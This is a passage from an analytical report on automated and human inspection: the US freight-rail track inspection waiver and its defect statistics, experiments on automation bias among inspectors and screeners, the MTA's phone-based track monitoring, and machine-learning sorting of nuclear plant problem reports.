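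A railroad can keep the reduced visits only while it has no more than 2.0 geometry defects per 100 miles tested. It also needs no more than 0.1 "multiclass drop" defects per 100 miles. These are places where the geometry is so poor that trains would have to slow down by at least two track classes to comply with the rules. FRA applies both limits to groups of lines that the railroad chooses, and the size of the group matters a great deal. Union Pacific put about 2,198 miles of track into ten groups, or 220 miles each on average. If it tests an average group once, a single multiclass drop defect breaks the limit:

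1 / 220 × 100 = 0.45 per 100 miles

BNSF divided nearly 24,000 miles into two reporting territories. If each counts as one group of about 12,000 miles, BNSF could find 11 such defects in a month, all on the same worn-out line, and still stay within the limit.

A railroad could also improve its figures by lowering the speed limit just before a geometry run, because the geometry standards are looser for slower track. FRA encourages lower limits where the track needs them, but the railroad must keep them in place until it has made the repair. Lowering a limit for the run and then raising it without repairing the track would count as an attempt to manipulate the data.

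Each month the railroads must report to FRA every defect, how they found it and what they did about it, along with any derailments and how much they have reduced visits. FRA publishes these reports with its own analysis. AAR had claimed that the waiver would lead to earlier repairs, fewer injuries to inspectors and greater efficiency. FRA said it needed data to confirm all three claims, but let each railroad decide whether to collect the data.

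### Why the two sides count defects so differently

AAR cites a test in which automated inspection found 200 times more defects than visual inspection. BMWED's *AAR Told Congress to Follow the Data. We Did* (2026) says that people found 7.9 times more defects than the machines in the first month of the waiver. Both figures could be right, because the result depends on which defects are counted.

Suppose 100 miles of track have 10 geometry defects and 90 of other kinds. These detection figures are invented:

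| Defects found per 100 miles | Machine | Inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry | 9 | 3 |
| Other kinds | 0 | 60 |
| Total | 9 | 63 |

The inspector finds seven times as many defects in total, but the machine finds three times as many geometry defects, the only kind both can detect. The totals mostly reflect the number of rotten ties and loose bolts, so only the geometry row shows which method is better at the same task.

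The railroads' own data follow this pattern. Before reducing visits, BNSF and Union Pacific had to send FRA their recent inspection records. BMWED counted the defects in them:

| Railroad | All defects found by people | Geometry defects found by people | Defects found by machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| BNSF | 7,142 | 156 | 719 |
| Union Pacific | 645 | 16 | 35 |

BMWED emphasises the totals. If everything the machines found was a geometry defect, they found 4.6 times as many of these defects as inspectors did at BNSF and 2.2 times as many at Union Pacific. However, inspectors at BNSF found at least 42 multiclass drop defects, while the machines found 10. The machines may have missed some of these defects or not passed over that track at the right time. BMWED says the records show that the machines ran in short, scattered segments.

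Even the geometry figures are only a rough comparison. People visited the track about eight times for every monthly machine run, and an unrepaired defect may appear in the counts several times. The totals also do not show how many defects both methods found.

In a fairer comparison for FRA, Al-Nazer, Raslear and colleagues (*Quantification of the Sensitivity of Two Prevalent Track Inspection Systems*, 2017) tested both methods on the same stretches of track in Virginia and Texas. At each site, four FRA inspectors took turns riding in a hi-rail vehicle and pressed a button wherever they saw a problem. A geometry system also made four runs, and a specialist removed likely false alarms from each run's results. An independent consultant then checked the track, mostly on foot, to establish which problems were real.

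Overall, the two methods were equally good at telling damaged track from sound track. The inspectors did better on the broadest category, any place that needed maintenance, while the machines did better on geometry problems that already endangered trains. Both methods leaned towards reporting no defect, so they missed many real defects.

The test conditions may have put both methods at a disadvantage. The researchers encouraged inspectors to stay in the vehicle, whereas at work they would get out to look at anything suspicious. The geometry system was mounted on a hi-rail vehicle, which is much lighter than a railcar and so puts less load on the track. The results still give a good reason to use both methods, because each did better on a different kind of problem. The researchers did not test how often either method should be used.

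### Where the 74% figure comes from

BMWED's best-known argument is that machines cannot detect 74% of defects. In April 2022, BMWED (2022) said that geometry systems could find only a quarter of the defects identified in FRA's track safety standards. Cardwell's testimony of June 2025 shows the calculation. He said inspectors must look for 23 kinds of defect, and that six of these concern geometry:

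6 / 23 = 26%

17 / 23 = 74%

The figure is therefore a share of the kinds of defect on a list, not of the defects that inspectors find. It has also varied. FreightWaves' *House panel wrangles on rail safety technology* reports that Cardwell told the same hearing that his members look for 27 kinds of defect and that machines miss 73% of those kinds. SMART-TD, another rail union, correctly describes the 73% as a share of "defect types" in *Fewer eyes mean more derailments*.

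BMWED has since changed what the 74% figure means. Its web page says that 74% of the defects "identified by human track inspectors" are of kinds the machines are not designed to detect. This does not follow from the list of 23 kinds of defect, because some kinds are much more common than others. The union's own count supports a higher figure, about 98%, because only 172 of the 7,787 defects that people found at BNSF and Union Pacific concerned geometry.

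Neither percentage measures danger, since overgrown weeds and a broken rail each count as one defect. Machines can also detect some defects indirectly. For example, they may measure the rails spreading because of a rotten tie. Cardwell also said that the defects geometry systems miss cause most of the derailments blamed on track. This claim matters more than the 74%, and the derailment reports that FRA now requires could help test it.

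### Whether monthly measurement makes up for fewer visits

Both sides accept that machines are useful for geometry and that people have to inspect the rest. They disagree about how much a railroad loses when an inspector comes half as often. A simple calculation shows why the answer depends on the defect. If inspections are T days apart and each has a chance p of finding a certain defect, the average delay before someone finds it is:

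Delay = T × (1/p − 1/2)

Suppose an inspector has a 50% chance of noticing a loose fastening on each visit, but only a 5% chance of noticing that the gauge is slightly too wide. A machine has a 90% chance of detecting the wide gauge. These rates are also invented, and the formula assumes that missing a defect once does not make a second miss more likely.

| Average delay in days | Inspector, twice a week | Inspector, once a week | Inspector, twice a month | Machine, once a month |
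|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose fastening | 5.3 | 10.5 | 22.5 | Never finds it |
| Slightly wide gauge | 68 | 137 | 293 | 18 |

A monthly machine run is far better at finding problems with the gauge than any of the schedules of inspectors' visits. But FRA's waiver doubles the delay in finding problems with the fastening, and AAR's proposal would have made it more than four times as long. Railroads could avoid this trade-off by adding machine runs and keeping all the visits, as BMWED wants.

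The railroads reply that every visit has a cost. Inspectors work close to moving trains, their vehicles are at risk at road crossings, and trains may have to slow down or stop for them. They would rather use inspectors to examine switches and rail joints closely, or to repair defects that machines have found. Reason Foundation's *Expanding automated track inspection can improve rail safety*, a comment in favour of the waiver, gives some support for this. It cites an analysis by AAR's research arm, MxV Rail, which found that inspectors spent about a quarter less time on the track after visits fell to once a week. If the visits really halved, the average one became 50% longer:

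0.75 / 0.5 = 1.5

Inspectors may have used the extra time to look more carefully, or just to check the machines' findings.

BMWED's strongest argument about judgement is that inspectors decide what needs attention first by considering recent weather, the traffic on the line, known trouble spots and the way several small faults combine. With automated inspection, managers and engineers make more of these decisions from computer reports. The waiver does not take away inspectors' authority over defects they find themselves. But weekly visits give them half as many chances to see how a soft spot changes after rain, and the change may not appear in the geometry data until the rails have moved.

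### The inspector's workload before the Joplin derailment

On 25 September 2021 an Amtrak passenger train derailed on BNSF track near Joplin, Montana, killing three people and injuring 49. The Independent's *Rail regulators accused of ignoring safety recommendations after shocking number of accidents* reports that the NTSB blamed worn rail and other track defects, among other causes. The NTSB said the BNSF inspector had probably missed the defects because of his workload. It also criticised FRA for not setting rules on inspectors' workloads, despite the NTSB's repeated recommendations to do so.

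The railroads can use this finding to argue that required visits do little good when the inspector has too much track to cover, and that a machine could do part of the job. Opponents of the waiver can cite the same NTSB report. Larsen and Titus (2025), the senior Democrats on the House committees that oversee railroads, quoted its warning that automated inspections "should not be used to supplant an inspector physically examining a track". The five geometry measurements also don't include rail wear.

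Fewer visits would let an overworked inspector spend longer on each mile if his territory stayed the same. If the railroad doubled his territory, he would be as rushed as before and would see each mile half as often. None of the waiver's 14 conditions limits how much track one inspector may cover.

### The waiver in use, and the derailments near Altoona

Union Pacific began using the waiver on 29 March 2026. BNSF followed on its southern territory on 5 April and set 5 July as the start date for the north. CSX told FRA that it would start on 1 July on more than 3,000 miles of route, including busy lines along the East Coast. According to BMWED, this would bring almost a third of the large railroads' track under the waiver.

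In its letter of 10 June, BMWED said that people found about 3,573 defects and machines about 454, based on the first monthly reports. The union's web page gives lower figures, which total 3,170 for people and 247 for machines across BNSF's southern territory and Union Pacific. Like the earlier totals, these cover every kind of defect, so they do not show which method is better at finding geometry defects.

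The union's other findings are more useful. BNSF reported more than 1,000 miles that its machines had not tested, and Union Pacific more than 100, although the waiver depends on monthly tests. In some places inspectors found defects after a machine had passed, but the machine failed only if the defect concerned geometry and existed at the time. Three of Union Pacific's groups exceeded the limit for multiclass drop defects, which should have brought back the normal visits there. In a group of average size, one such defect would exceed the limit.

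BMWED also counted three derailments on Union Pacific's waiver territory in just over a month. It gave no causes and no earlier rate for comparison, so the count does not show that the waiver made derailments more likely. The union wants Congress to pass the Secure Tracks Act, a bipartisan bill that would write the twice-weekly visits into law.

Norfolk Southern's line through Altoona, Pennsylvania, came under the waiver on 2 August, according to BMWED. Four trains derailed just west of the city in 2026. WPSU's *Third train derailment this year near Horseshoe Curve, investigators looking into cause* (2026) reports that the first three derailments involved about 65 cars on 6 February, 17 on 7 March and 12 on 11 August. The fourth was on 23 October. The first two happened before the waiver applied there, and the railroad told FRA that one had a mechanical cause and the other a track problem.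 In August, the railroad said it was looking into the cause of the third derailment, which the NTSB was not investigating.

Norfolk Southern says it has not reduced visual inspections in the region and uses automated inspection there only as a supplement, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026), published on 30 October. If so, people were still inspecting the track as often as usual when the trains derailed in August and October, and neither derailment is evidence about what happens when inspectors come half as often.

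## Experiments with inspectors who use automated aids

Under the American track waiver, an employee can reject a machine's reading as an error, but railroad records rarely show whether the employee was right. In an experiment, researchers can plant wrong answers in a tool's output and see whether inspectors notice them. They can also measure two kinds of error separately. An inspector may accept a false indication (a mark on something sound) or miss a defect that the aid did not mark. The first error usually wastes a good part, while the second can leave a cracked one in service.

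### Trainees who checked an aid's report

*Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)* (Bertović, 2016) reports the experiment closest to maintenance. Non-destructive testing means looking for flaws in a part without damaging it. Marija Bertović, a psychologist working at BAM, Germany's federal institute for materials research, recruited 70 trainee inspectors and analysed the results of 68. The trainees knew the basics of the trade but had never evaluated test data.

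After half an hour's practice, each trainee received seven images of welds. The images came from a method that detects flaws by their effect on electric currents in the metal, and they contained 36 real defects. The trainees also received report sheets, supposedly from automatic software, that listed each defect and its size. They had to check that the list was complete and the sizes were right. Bertović had prepared the sheets herself and planted seven errors.

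| Type of error | Planted in the aid's report | Planted errors the average trainee accepted | Errors in the average trainee's final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing defects | 3 | 1.75 | 2.06 |
| False indications | 2 | 1.07 | 1.47 |
| Wrong sizes | 2 | 0.97 | 4.82 |
| Total | 7 | 3.79 | 8.35 |

The trainees made both errors at similar rates. They overlooked 58% of the defects that the aid had left out and accepted 54% of its false indications. Every trainee accepted at least one planted error.

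Even so, their final reports omitted fewer defects and contained fewer false indications than the aid's. They did worse than the aid only at sizing defects, which matters because size helps to determine whether a defect is critical. About 71% of participants changed at least one correct size. Bertović suspects that they misapplied the measuring rule, which required a separate calculation for each defect, so the changes may have had little to do with distrust of the aid.

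The experiment had no group that worked without the aid. Unaided trainees might have overlooked some of the same defects, so automation bias may not explain the whole 58%. Screen recordings of 44 trainees provide some evidence of automation bias. Those who overlooked two or three of the missing defects had zoomed in and measured less often than the others, and only 39% of the 44 followed the instruction to measure every defect.

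### People and software inspecting engine blades

In *Comparative Analysis of Human Operators and Advanced Technologies in the Visual Inspection*, Aust and Pons (2022) tested 50 people who worked in engine maintenance. Eighteen inspected parts every day, and the rest were engineers and assembly workers who did so less often. All 50 looked for dents, nicks, tears and other damage on compressor blades. Three tools then inspected the same blades: a program that compared each blade's outline with that of an undamaged one, a commercial prototype that used machine learning, and a 3D scanner.

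| What they inspected | People's accuracy | Tool's accuracy | People's time per blade | Tool's time per blade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of removed blades | 76% | 49% (outline program) | 15 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| Pictures from inside an assembled engine | 64% | 47% (machine learning) | 21 seconds | 0.025 seconds |
| Blades held in the hand | 84% | 100% (3D scanner) | 22 seconds | 55 seconds |

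The software's main weakness was missing defects. The outline program found only 42% of them, partly because its developers designed it for damage to the blade's edges, not dents on its surface. The machine-learning prototype found no bent blades. But it raised only half as many false alarms as people did, and the outline program found every curled blade tip, while people missed 11%.

Each of the three tools gave the same answer both times it inspected a blade, whereas people agreed with their own earlier decision 82.5% of the time. Because the tools are consistent, running one again on the same photographs would find none of the defects it missed the first time, but a person might find some on a second look.

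These results do not measure automation bias, because nobody used a tool's output to make a decision. The machine learning figure is also an outdated guide to what software can do. It came from one prototype tested on still pictures, whereas in practice it would have analysed video showing each blade from several angles.

In *Human machine collaborative automation strategies for ultrasonic phased array data analysis*, Tunukovic, McKnight and colleagues (2025) used several machine-learning models together to analyse ultrasonic scans of carbon-fibre aircraft parts. This improved a score that combines missed defects and false alarms by up to 17.2% over a single model. The software analysed two samples in 57 and 94 seconds, whereas people need hours for larger components. Neither figure measures whether an inspector would notice the software's remaining mistakes.

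### Whether experience protects

Bertović's trainees were beginners, but the evidence does not suggest that experts would do better. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of earlier experiments, found automation bias in both beginners and experts, and in teams as well as individuals. Bertović cites research on airline pilots in which the more experienced ones were less likely to notice a problem that the automation had failed to report.

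Professionals can also make the opposite mistake and ignore a correct alarm. Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, tested 122 airport security screeners in a simulation with software that flagged possible explosives in X-ray images of cabin bags. The aid helped little where screeners already did well without it, but a good aid helped a great deal where they did poorly.

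The benefit depended on whether screeners believed the alarms. In one version, the software raised a false alarm on 20% of harmless bags, and 30% of its alarms were real. Hügli and colleagues found that screeners then ignored about half of the true alarms on explosives that were hard to see. They recommend giving screeners clear instructions on how to respond whenever fewer than half the alarms are real, as in the invented gearbox example earlier, where 8% were.

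Doubting such alarms is reasonable on average, but here it led the screeners to dismiss true alarms in the cases where they most needed help. A company that trains its inspectors only to distrust the tool could therefore reduce automation bias but miss more defects.

### Telling people how reliable the aid is

Bertović tested the simplest remedy, which is to tell inspectors how often the aid is wrong. Half the trainees heard that the aid's results were "almost always correct", and the other half heard that they were "not always correct". The wording made no significant difference to how they rated the aid afterwards.

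The test was weak because the two descriptions are close in meaning and the trainees soon had better information from the aid itself, which made its first error by the tenth defect. Trainees who caught an error early later accepted fewer of the planted errors, 2.9 on average compared with 4.1. The early discovery may have made them more careful, or they may have caught the error early because they were already careful.

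An aid can also state how confident it is about each item. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, tested this with 18 students at Tsinghua University in China, who searched X-ray images of subway passengers' bags for knives, guns and other forbidden items. Each student knew that the simulated aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. In one block of 100 images, the aid labelled every bag either "Danger" or "Safe". In another, it added two less certain labels, which divided the bags like this:

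| Label | Bags with a forbidden item, 70% reliable aid | Bags with a forbidden item, 90% reliable aid |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | 69% | 89% |
| Warning | 41% | 43% |
| Possible safe | 20% | 22% |
| Safe | 9% | 2% |

The extra labels carried information but did not reliably help. Zhou measured performance with d′, an index of how well someone tells bad items from good ones. With the 70% and 80% reliable aids, scores did not differ significantly between two and four labels. With the 90% reliable aid, students scored 1.87 with four labels, much lower than with two and lower than the aid's own score of 2.56. They could have matched the aid by treating "Warning" as "Danger" and "Possible safe" as "Safe". Zhou suggests that the ambiguous labels confused students and gave them more chances to make mistakes.

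The result needs repeating with more people, since there were only six students at each level of reliability. Zhou also excluded one man because he was less accurate than the aid, although the experiment was partly testing whether people do worse than the aid. The paper does not give separate rates for missed items and false alarms, so it is unclear which increased.

The students' acceptance of the aid depended on its reliability. Zhou's third design hid every bag that the aid classified as safe, so students checked only bags marked "Danger". Students with the 70% reliable aid called this design unacceptable because it would have hidden nine of every 30 forbidden items. Those with the 90% reliable aid rated the design highest of the three, though it would have hidden three of every 30. Most of the differences in ratings were not statistically significant.

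### Letting trainees meet the aid's failures

Personal experience of a failure seems to work better than a warning, at least for the kind of failure the trainee has met. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system and analysed data from 23 of them. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and recommended a repair. All the students were told that the aid might fail. For half of them, it also failed to report two of the ten faults in training.

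In the 100-minute test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard a warning, 80% missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had experienced such failures in training. When the aid missed another fault later in the test, the two groups missed it at similar rates, 22% and 18%. The first group had apparently learned from one real miss what the second had learned in training, but in a hangar such a miss could destroy an engine.

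The training did not help students deal with wrong advice. When the aid misdiagnosed the last fault, 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. An earlier experiment by the same laboratory found the reverse pattern. Students who met false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not watch the system more closely when the aid gave no alert.

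An inspector would therefore need to meet both kinds of failure in training, such as a crack the software has not marked and a scratch it has marked as a crack. This need not make the training longer, since both groups of students trained for the same time. The cost came afterwards. During quiet periods, the students who had met failures called up information 19.1 times a minute, compared with 14.4 for the others:

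19.1 / 14.4 = 1.33

These inspectors did about a third more checking, nearly all of it while the aid was working properly. An employer who introduced the aid to save time may not welcome the extra checking.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reaches the more pessimistic conclusion that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. The experiment with the life-support system is consistent with this. Training greatly reduced one error in a small group of students on a single day, but 18% of them still made it, and most of the students still followed the false diagnosis.

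### Asking for the inspector's judgement first

An inspector who has not seen the aid's answer cannot be influenced by it. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) develops this argument for safety engineers who use AI to list the ways a machine could cause harm. When engineers start from the AI's list, they tend to think along the same lines, spend most of their effort checking what is already there, and doubt any danger they notice that the AI did not list. Managers may also give them less time because the first draft took only minutes. Siddique argues that these effects multiply.

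Suppose that a tool finds 60% of the defects in a set of parts and an inspector working alone finds 70%. If they work independently and the company acts on everything either of them finds, they miss only what both overlook:

1 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.88

Now suppose the inspector sees the tool's list first. The chance of finding a defect that is not on it falls to 70% of its normal value because of narrower thinking, then to 50% of that because checking the list takes up time, and to 80% of that because of self-doubt. The chance is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.8, or about 0.2, and the total becomes:

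0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68

The pair would find slightly less than the inspector alone. All these figures are invented. Siddique's argument is also theoretical, and its claim that engineers spend 60% to 70% of their effort checking the AI's output is an estimate. The same independence would help when one person checks another, and Bertović recommends that the second inspector not know what the first one found.

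Her own experiments on people who check each other's work gave a more hopeful result. Participants who believed that a colleague would check their results worked as well as those who believed they were working alone. Other participants checked a colleague's flawed report and improved on it, even if they had heard that the colleague was very experienced. However, the report contained 13 errors, so the colleague's unreliability was easier to notice than that of a tool that is nearly always right.

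The main cost of judging first is time, because the inspector has to search every part. The engine-blade results give a rough idea of how much. Suppose 100 blades in a batch of 1,000 are damaged. With the outline program's measured error rates, it would flag 42 of the damaged blades and 250 of the sound ones. At 15 seconds each, the work would take:

Inspecting all the blades: 1,000 × 15 seconds = 4.2 hours

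Inspecting only the flagged blades: 292 × 15 seconds = 1.2 hours

Saving the three hours would mean that nobody looked at 58 damaged blades. The extra hours would be much harder to justify if the tool missed only one or two. A company could limit the extra hours by requiring an unaided judgement only for parts whose failure would endanger the aircraft.

### Showing the evidence

Some tools can display their measurements and leave the conclusion to the inspector. The 3D scanner in the blade study could colour each blade by how far its surface departed from the correct shape, or just mark the blade as acceptable or unacceptable. An inspector can use the colours to judge the blade, but can only accept or reject a verdict.

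Evidence can help only if the inspector looks at it and is willing to let it change the decision. In the life-support experiment, when diagnosing earlier faults, students who later caught the false diagnosis had routinely checked 89% of the relevant readings, compared with 49% for those who followed it. But a fifth of those who followed it had opened every reading they needed to prove it wrong. Something similar may have happened with the welds, where trainees who accepted more of the aid's false indications and wrong sizes had zoomed in less than the others but had measured the defects about as often.

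In both experiments, people saw the aid's recommendation together with the evidence, and the recommendation may have influenced how they read the measurements. Neither experiment tested people with the evidence alone, so the experiments do not show whether removing the recommendation would have helped, or how much longer the decisions would have taken.

### Whether people and tools together do better than either alone

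Inspection is a task of judging and deciding, and research on AI outside maintenance suggests caution about combining people and AI in such tasks. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) draws on meta-analysis, which pools the results of many experiments. It reports that people working with AI tend to do worse than the AI alone when the task is to judge or decide, but tend to gain from working together when the task is to create something.

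Comparing the team only with the AI can be misleading, since a person alone might do better than both. Zhou did not test the students without the aid, but estimates that most would have had a d′ of about 2. Together with the reported gains over the aid alone, this allows a rough comparison:

| Aid | Aid alone | Student alone (estimate) | Student with aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% reliable, two labels | 1.05 | 2 | 1.8 |
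| 80% reliable, two labels | 1.68 | 2 | 2.4 |
| 90% reliable, two labels | 2.56 | 2 | 2.8 |
| 90% reliable, four labels | 2.56 | 2 | 1.9 |

With the 70% reliable aid, the students did much better than the aid but perhaps slightly worse than they would have done without it. With two labels and a more reliable aid, they did better than either they or the aid would have done alone. The last row fits Tong's pattern, although it differs from the row above only in the labels, not in the aid's reliability. With so few students, the small differences could be due to chance.

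The weld experiment suggests another way to improve the combination, which is to limit what each side may change. The trainees were good at adding defects that the aid had missed and bad at correcting sizes. Suppose they had been free to add defects but not to delete or resize the aid's entries, and had otherwise behaved in the same way. The average report would have contained:

| Type of error | Aid alone | Trainee free to change anything | Trainee allowed only to add |
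|---|---|---|---|
| Missing defects | 3 | 2.06 | 1.75 |
| False indications | 2 | 1.47 | 2.40 |
| Wrong sizes | 2 | 4.82 | 2, plus any among the added defects |

The trainees would have added 1.25 of the missing defects on average. Even if they had measured all of those wrongly, the total would have been 7.4 errors instead of 8.35. But each report would have contained about one more false indication, which someone would have had to investigate.

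## Designs in service that leave the decision to a person

The weld experiment suggested letting people add to a tool's findings but not delete any. New York's subway has tried the reverse, with machine-learning software adding places for track inspectors to check while their usual walks continued. At US nuclear plants, machine-learning software helps staff sort reports of problems, and at least one plant operator lets it sort some of them alone.

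How much people contribute in these designs depends on whether they see evidence the tool doesn't have, have time to check, and can disagree without penalty. It also depends on whether anyone looks at what the tool did not flag.

### Phones that listen for bad track

From September 2024 to January 2025, the Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the New York City subway, had six Google Pixel phones on four subway cars, according to Engadget's *MTA strapped Google Pixels to subway cars to spot track defects*. Some phones were inside the cars, and others were underneath with an extra microphone. *The New York City Subway Is Using Google Pixels to Listen* explains that the MTA wanted to know whether cheap equipment could supplement its inspectors.

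The prototype, TrackInspect, collected 335 million sensor readings, a million GPS positions and 1,200 hours of sound on the A line, according to the joint announcement *MTA and Google Public Sector Announce Preventive Track Maintenance Pilot Program* (Google Cloud, 2025). The team used these recordings and the MTA's database of known defects to train a model, which marked places where the track might be faulty. Inspectors went to those places and reported whether they found a defect, and the team used their reports to train the model further.

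TrackInspect identified 92% of the defect locations that inspectors had found. The announcement does not describe the 8% it missed or give a false-alarm rate. The false-alarm rate matters because software that marked every yard of track would score 100%. It is also unclear whether the team tested the model on defects that were not in its training data. If not, the model may have partly memorised the defects it was tested on.

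The MTA could learn more from the same trial by counting the defects that only the software found. Suppose inspectors found 100 defects on their own, the software marked 92 of them, and inspectors confirmed another 30 at places that only the software had marked. Of the software's 122 real defects, the inspectors had found 92 without its help, or 75%. If they found the same share of all defects, the total would be:

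100 × 122 / 92 = 133

Together the two methods found 130, so about three would remain undetected. The number could be higher, because this estimate assumes that the two methods miss different things, and a crack inside a rail may be both silent and invisible.

Inspectors could look at the rail at each marked place, which gave them evidence the software lacked. Their job included disagreeing with the software, since the model had to be trained on which of its marks were wrong. The announcement does not mention any penalty for disagreeing, or how many places inspectors had to visit. The extra work was probably manageable with phones on only four cars, but the MTA hopes to extend the method to the whole subway. Route Fifty's *AI could aid public transit track inspections* (2025) points out that trains there may pass inspectors at any hour.

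People also examined the track that the software had not marked. Inspectors walk all 665 miles of track, and geometry cars measure it three times a year. Nobody could have calculated the 92% without the defects that inspectors found on their own. Those finds are also the best source of examples of defects the model has missed. If inspectors visited only the marked places, their answers would train the model to raise fewer false alarms, but it would keep missing the same defects. American freight railroads give up some of this protection when they use the track inspection waiver to halve their inspectors' visits.

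TrackInspect also included a language model that answered inspectors' questions about maintenance history, procedures and repair standards. Inspectors can check a marked place by looking at the rail, but they can't tell that way whether the model has quoted the right repair standard, so a wrong answer could do more harm than a false alarm. The announcement gives no accuracy figure for the language model.

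In February 2025 the MTA and Google said they would expand the prototype into a pilot programme, and the MTA invited other companies to offer sensors and analysis. Neither the MTA nor Google appears to have published results from the pilot. In 2026 a technology programme that the MTA co-founded tested another company's track sensors on PATH, a commuter railway that serves New York and New Jersey, according to Mass Transit's *Transit Tech Lab unveils proof-of-concept results from 2026 cohort*.

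### Sorting problem reports at nuclear plants

US nuclear plants must promptly find and correct "conditions adverse to quality", which include faults that could affect safety. An employee who notices a problem files a condition report, which is then screened for importance and urgency. NEI's *CAP Intelligent Advisor* notes that the problems recorded range from a cracked sidewalk to a potentially unsafe operating condition. According to R&D World's *Machine Intelligence for Review and Analysis of Condition Logs and Entries (MIRACLE)*, dozens of people at each plant review hundreds of these reports a week.

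*Automating Corrective Action Programs in the Nuclear Industry* (2022), a report for the American energy research institute EPRI, is the fullest account of how plants automate this work. Nuclearn, which sells such software, wrote it from utilities' questionnaire answers and public presentations. The report does not name the utilities, and their practice may have changed since then.

A plant at Utility D handled about 9,000 reports a year. Five or six people screened them in four sessions a week, with input from another 20 to 30. The screeners decided whether each condition was adverse, how severe it was and which department should deal with it. Managers reviewed the results three times a week. Screening cost about $112 per report.

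The software learns from old reports and the categories that screeners gave them, then proposes a category for each new report, usually with a confidence score. Idaho National Laboratory, a government research centre, developed one such program, MIRACLE. Its developer told Reuters Events, in *AI gains ground in nuclear industry*, that it combines ChatGPT-type language processing with custom neural networks. Krome, Al Rashdan and colleagues claim in *MIRACLE* that the program performs 5% better than competing products and could save a plant the equivalent of several full-time staff, but they give no data for either claim.

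Three utilities in EPRI's survey reported accuracy figures, all for other software:

| Utility | Reported accuracy | Use |
|---|---|---|
| D | 96.9% on whether the condition was adverse, 83.1% on severity, 80.0% on both | Proposed categories to the screening group |
| E | About 79% on priority | Did not go beyond a pilot |
| G | 100% on severity, for reports the software handled alone | Handled about 20% of reports alone |

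Even the 79% may overstate how well the software can judge severity. EPRI says that in a typical plant, about 80% of reports belong in the lowest severity category, 19% in the middle and 1% at the top. If Utility E's reports were similar, a program that put every report in the lowest category would have been right about 80% of the time.

Utility G's 100% figure also warrants caution. For almost two years its software only made proposals, which appeared on the form before the screeners reviewed it. EPRI recommends measuring accuracy at this stage by recording which entries people change. This method counts every unchanged entry as correct, but the trainees in Bertović's experiment failed to correct about half of the planted errors. EPRI does not explain how Utility G arrived at its figure.

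### Choosing a confidence threshold

Once a utility trusts the software, it can let reports above a certain confidence score skip the screeners and send them only the rest. EPRI illustrates the choice with invented costs. If the software saves $100 by handling a report correctly and costs the plant $2,400 by getting one wrong, the threshold that saves the most money is:

2,400 / (2,400 + 100) = 96%

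At that level, the 96 correct decisions in every 100 reports save $9,600, and the four mistakes cost $9,600. Lowering the threshold would add mistakes that cost more than the added correct decisions save.

The result depends heavily on the cost of a mistake. If the software files a serious safety fault as minor and the mistake costs $1 million, the threshold becomes:

1,000,000 / (1,000,000 + 100) = 99.99%

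Showing that any software is that reliable would be very hard. By the statistical rule used earlier for the F-35's parts records, someone would have to check about 30,000 decisions without finding a mistake. Utility D's plant would take more than three years to produce that many reports.

The software's confidence scores may also be wrong. EPRI warns that they almost always need correction, and that a model fitted too closely to old reports can give wrong answers very high confidence scores. It advises utilities to start with a very high confidence threshold and lower it slowly. Utility G began by letting about 10% of reports skip the screening committee, later raised the share to 20%, and planned to raise it further.

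### Rare and serious reports

Serious reports are so rare that overall accuracy says almost nothing about them. At Utility A, fewer than 1% of about 410,000 reports fell into the top three severity levels. *A Knowledge-Informed Large Language Model Framework for U.S. Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown* (2024) shows the problem in a related task, finding events that could start an accident while a reactor is shut down. The first stage, a statistical formula that counts patterns of words, was right about 95.9% of the test events. It correctly dismissed 3,094 of the 3,221 ordinary events but missed seven of the 58 that mattered. A program that dismissed everything would have had a higher accuracy:

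3,221 / 3,279 = 98.2%

EPRI therefore expects plants to keep sending highly critical reports to people. It also suggests using fixed rules to send people any report that mentions safety culture or comes from an auditor, and a separate program to pick out reports unlike any in the training data.

These safeguards work only if the report contains some sign that the problem is serious. An employee who does not recognise a problem may make it sound harmless. The engineers who found a steel particle in G-REDL's gearbox thought it was plating, and a report from them would probably have said so. Software that reads only the text would have had no basis for flagging the mistake. A human screener might also have accepted the explanation, but could have telephoned the engineers or asked for a laboratory test.

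A plant that uses a newer language model can change what counts as serious by editing the model's instructions. In *Classification of Safety Events at Nuclear Sites using Large Language Models* (2024), researchers asked a model to separate safety events from other reports. After finding false alarms, they told the model to leave out events with very little potential for harm. Such an edit may save screeners a lot of reading, but someone needs to test whether it also hides reports they should see.

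### Checking the reports that skip the screeners

At Utility G, the reports that the software handles alone go straight to a management review with the category already filled in. Managers can still spot a mistake, and they may have knowledge of the plant that the software lacks, but they have no separate opinion from a screener to compare with the software's category.

EPRI recommends that utilities also send a random 5% to 10% of these reports through ordinary screening, without telling the screeners which ones. Utilities would then use the screeners' decisions to measure the software's accuracy and as new training data. EPRI warns against training the model on its own past decisions, because doing so could increase its confidence in wrong decisions.

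If Utility G's software handled 20% of 20,000 reports a year, a 5% sample would contain:

20,000 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 200 reports

Suppose the software misclassified 1% of the reports it handled, or 40 a year. The sample would include two of these on average, enough to suggest a problem but not to measure it well. If only one of the 40 was serious, the sample would have a 5% chance of including it. Random sampling can therefore reveal that the software is getting worse, but it will probably miss a single dangerous mistake. A utility could improve the odds by sampling more of the reports about the equipment that matters most to safety.

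EPRI found no specific quality-control methods of this kind at the utilities it surveyed, and none of the utilities monitored the software as a core system. In most projects, people still reviewed almost all of the software's output, so sampling was less urgent. Sampling becomes more important as utilities let more reports through without a screener's review.

### Time to check, and freedom to disagree

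Automation could give screeners more time for difficult reports, and EPRI says some plants may use it that way. Screeners may process fewer reports per hour because the software handles the easy ones. A manager who holds them to the old rate would leave them too little time for the difficult ones.

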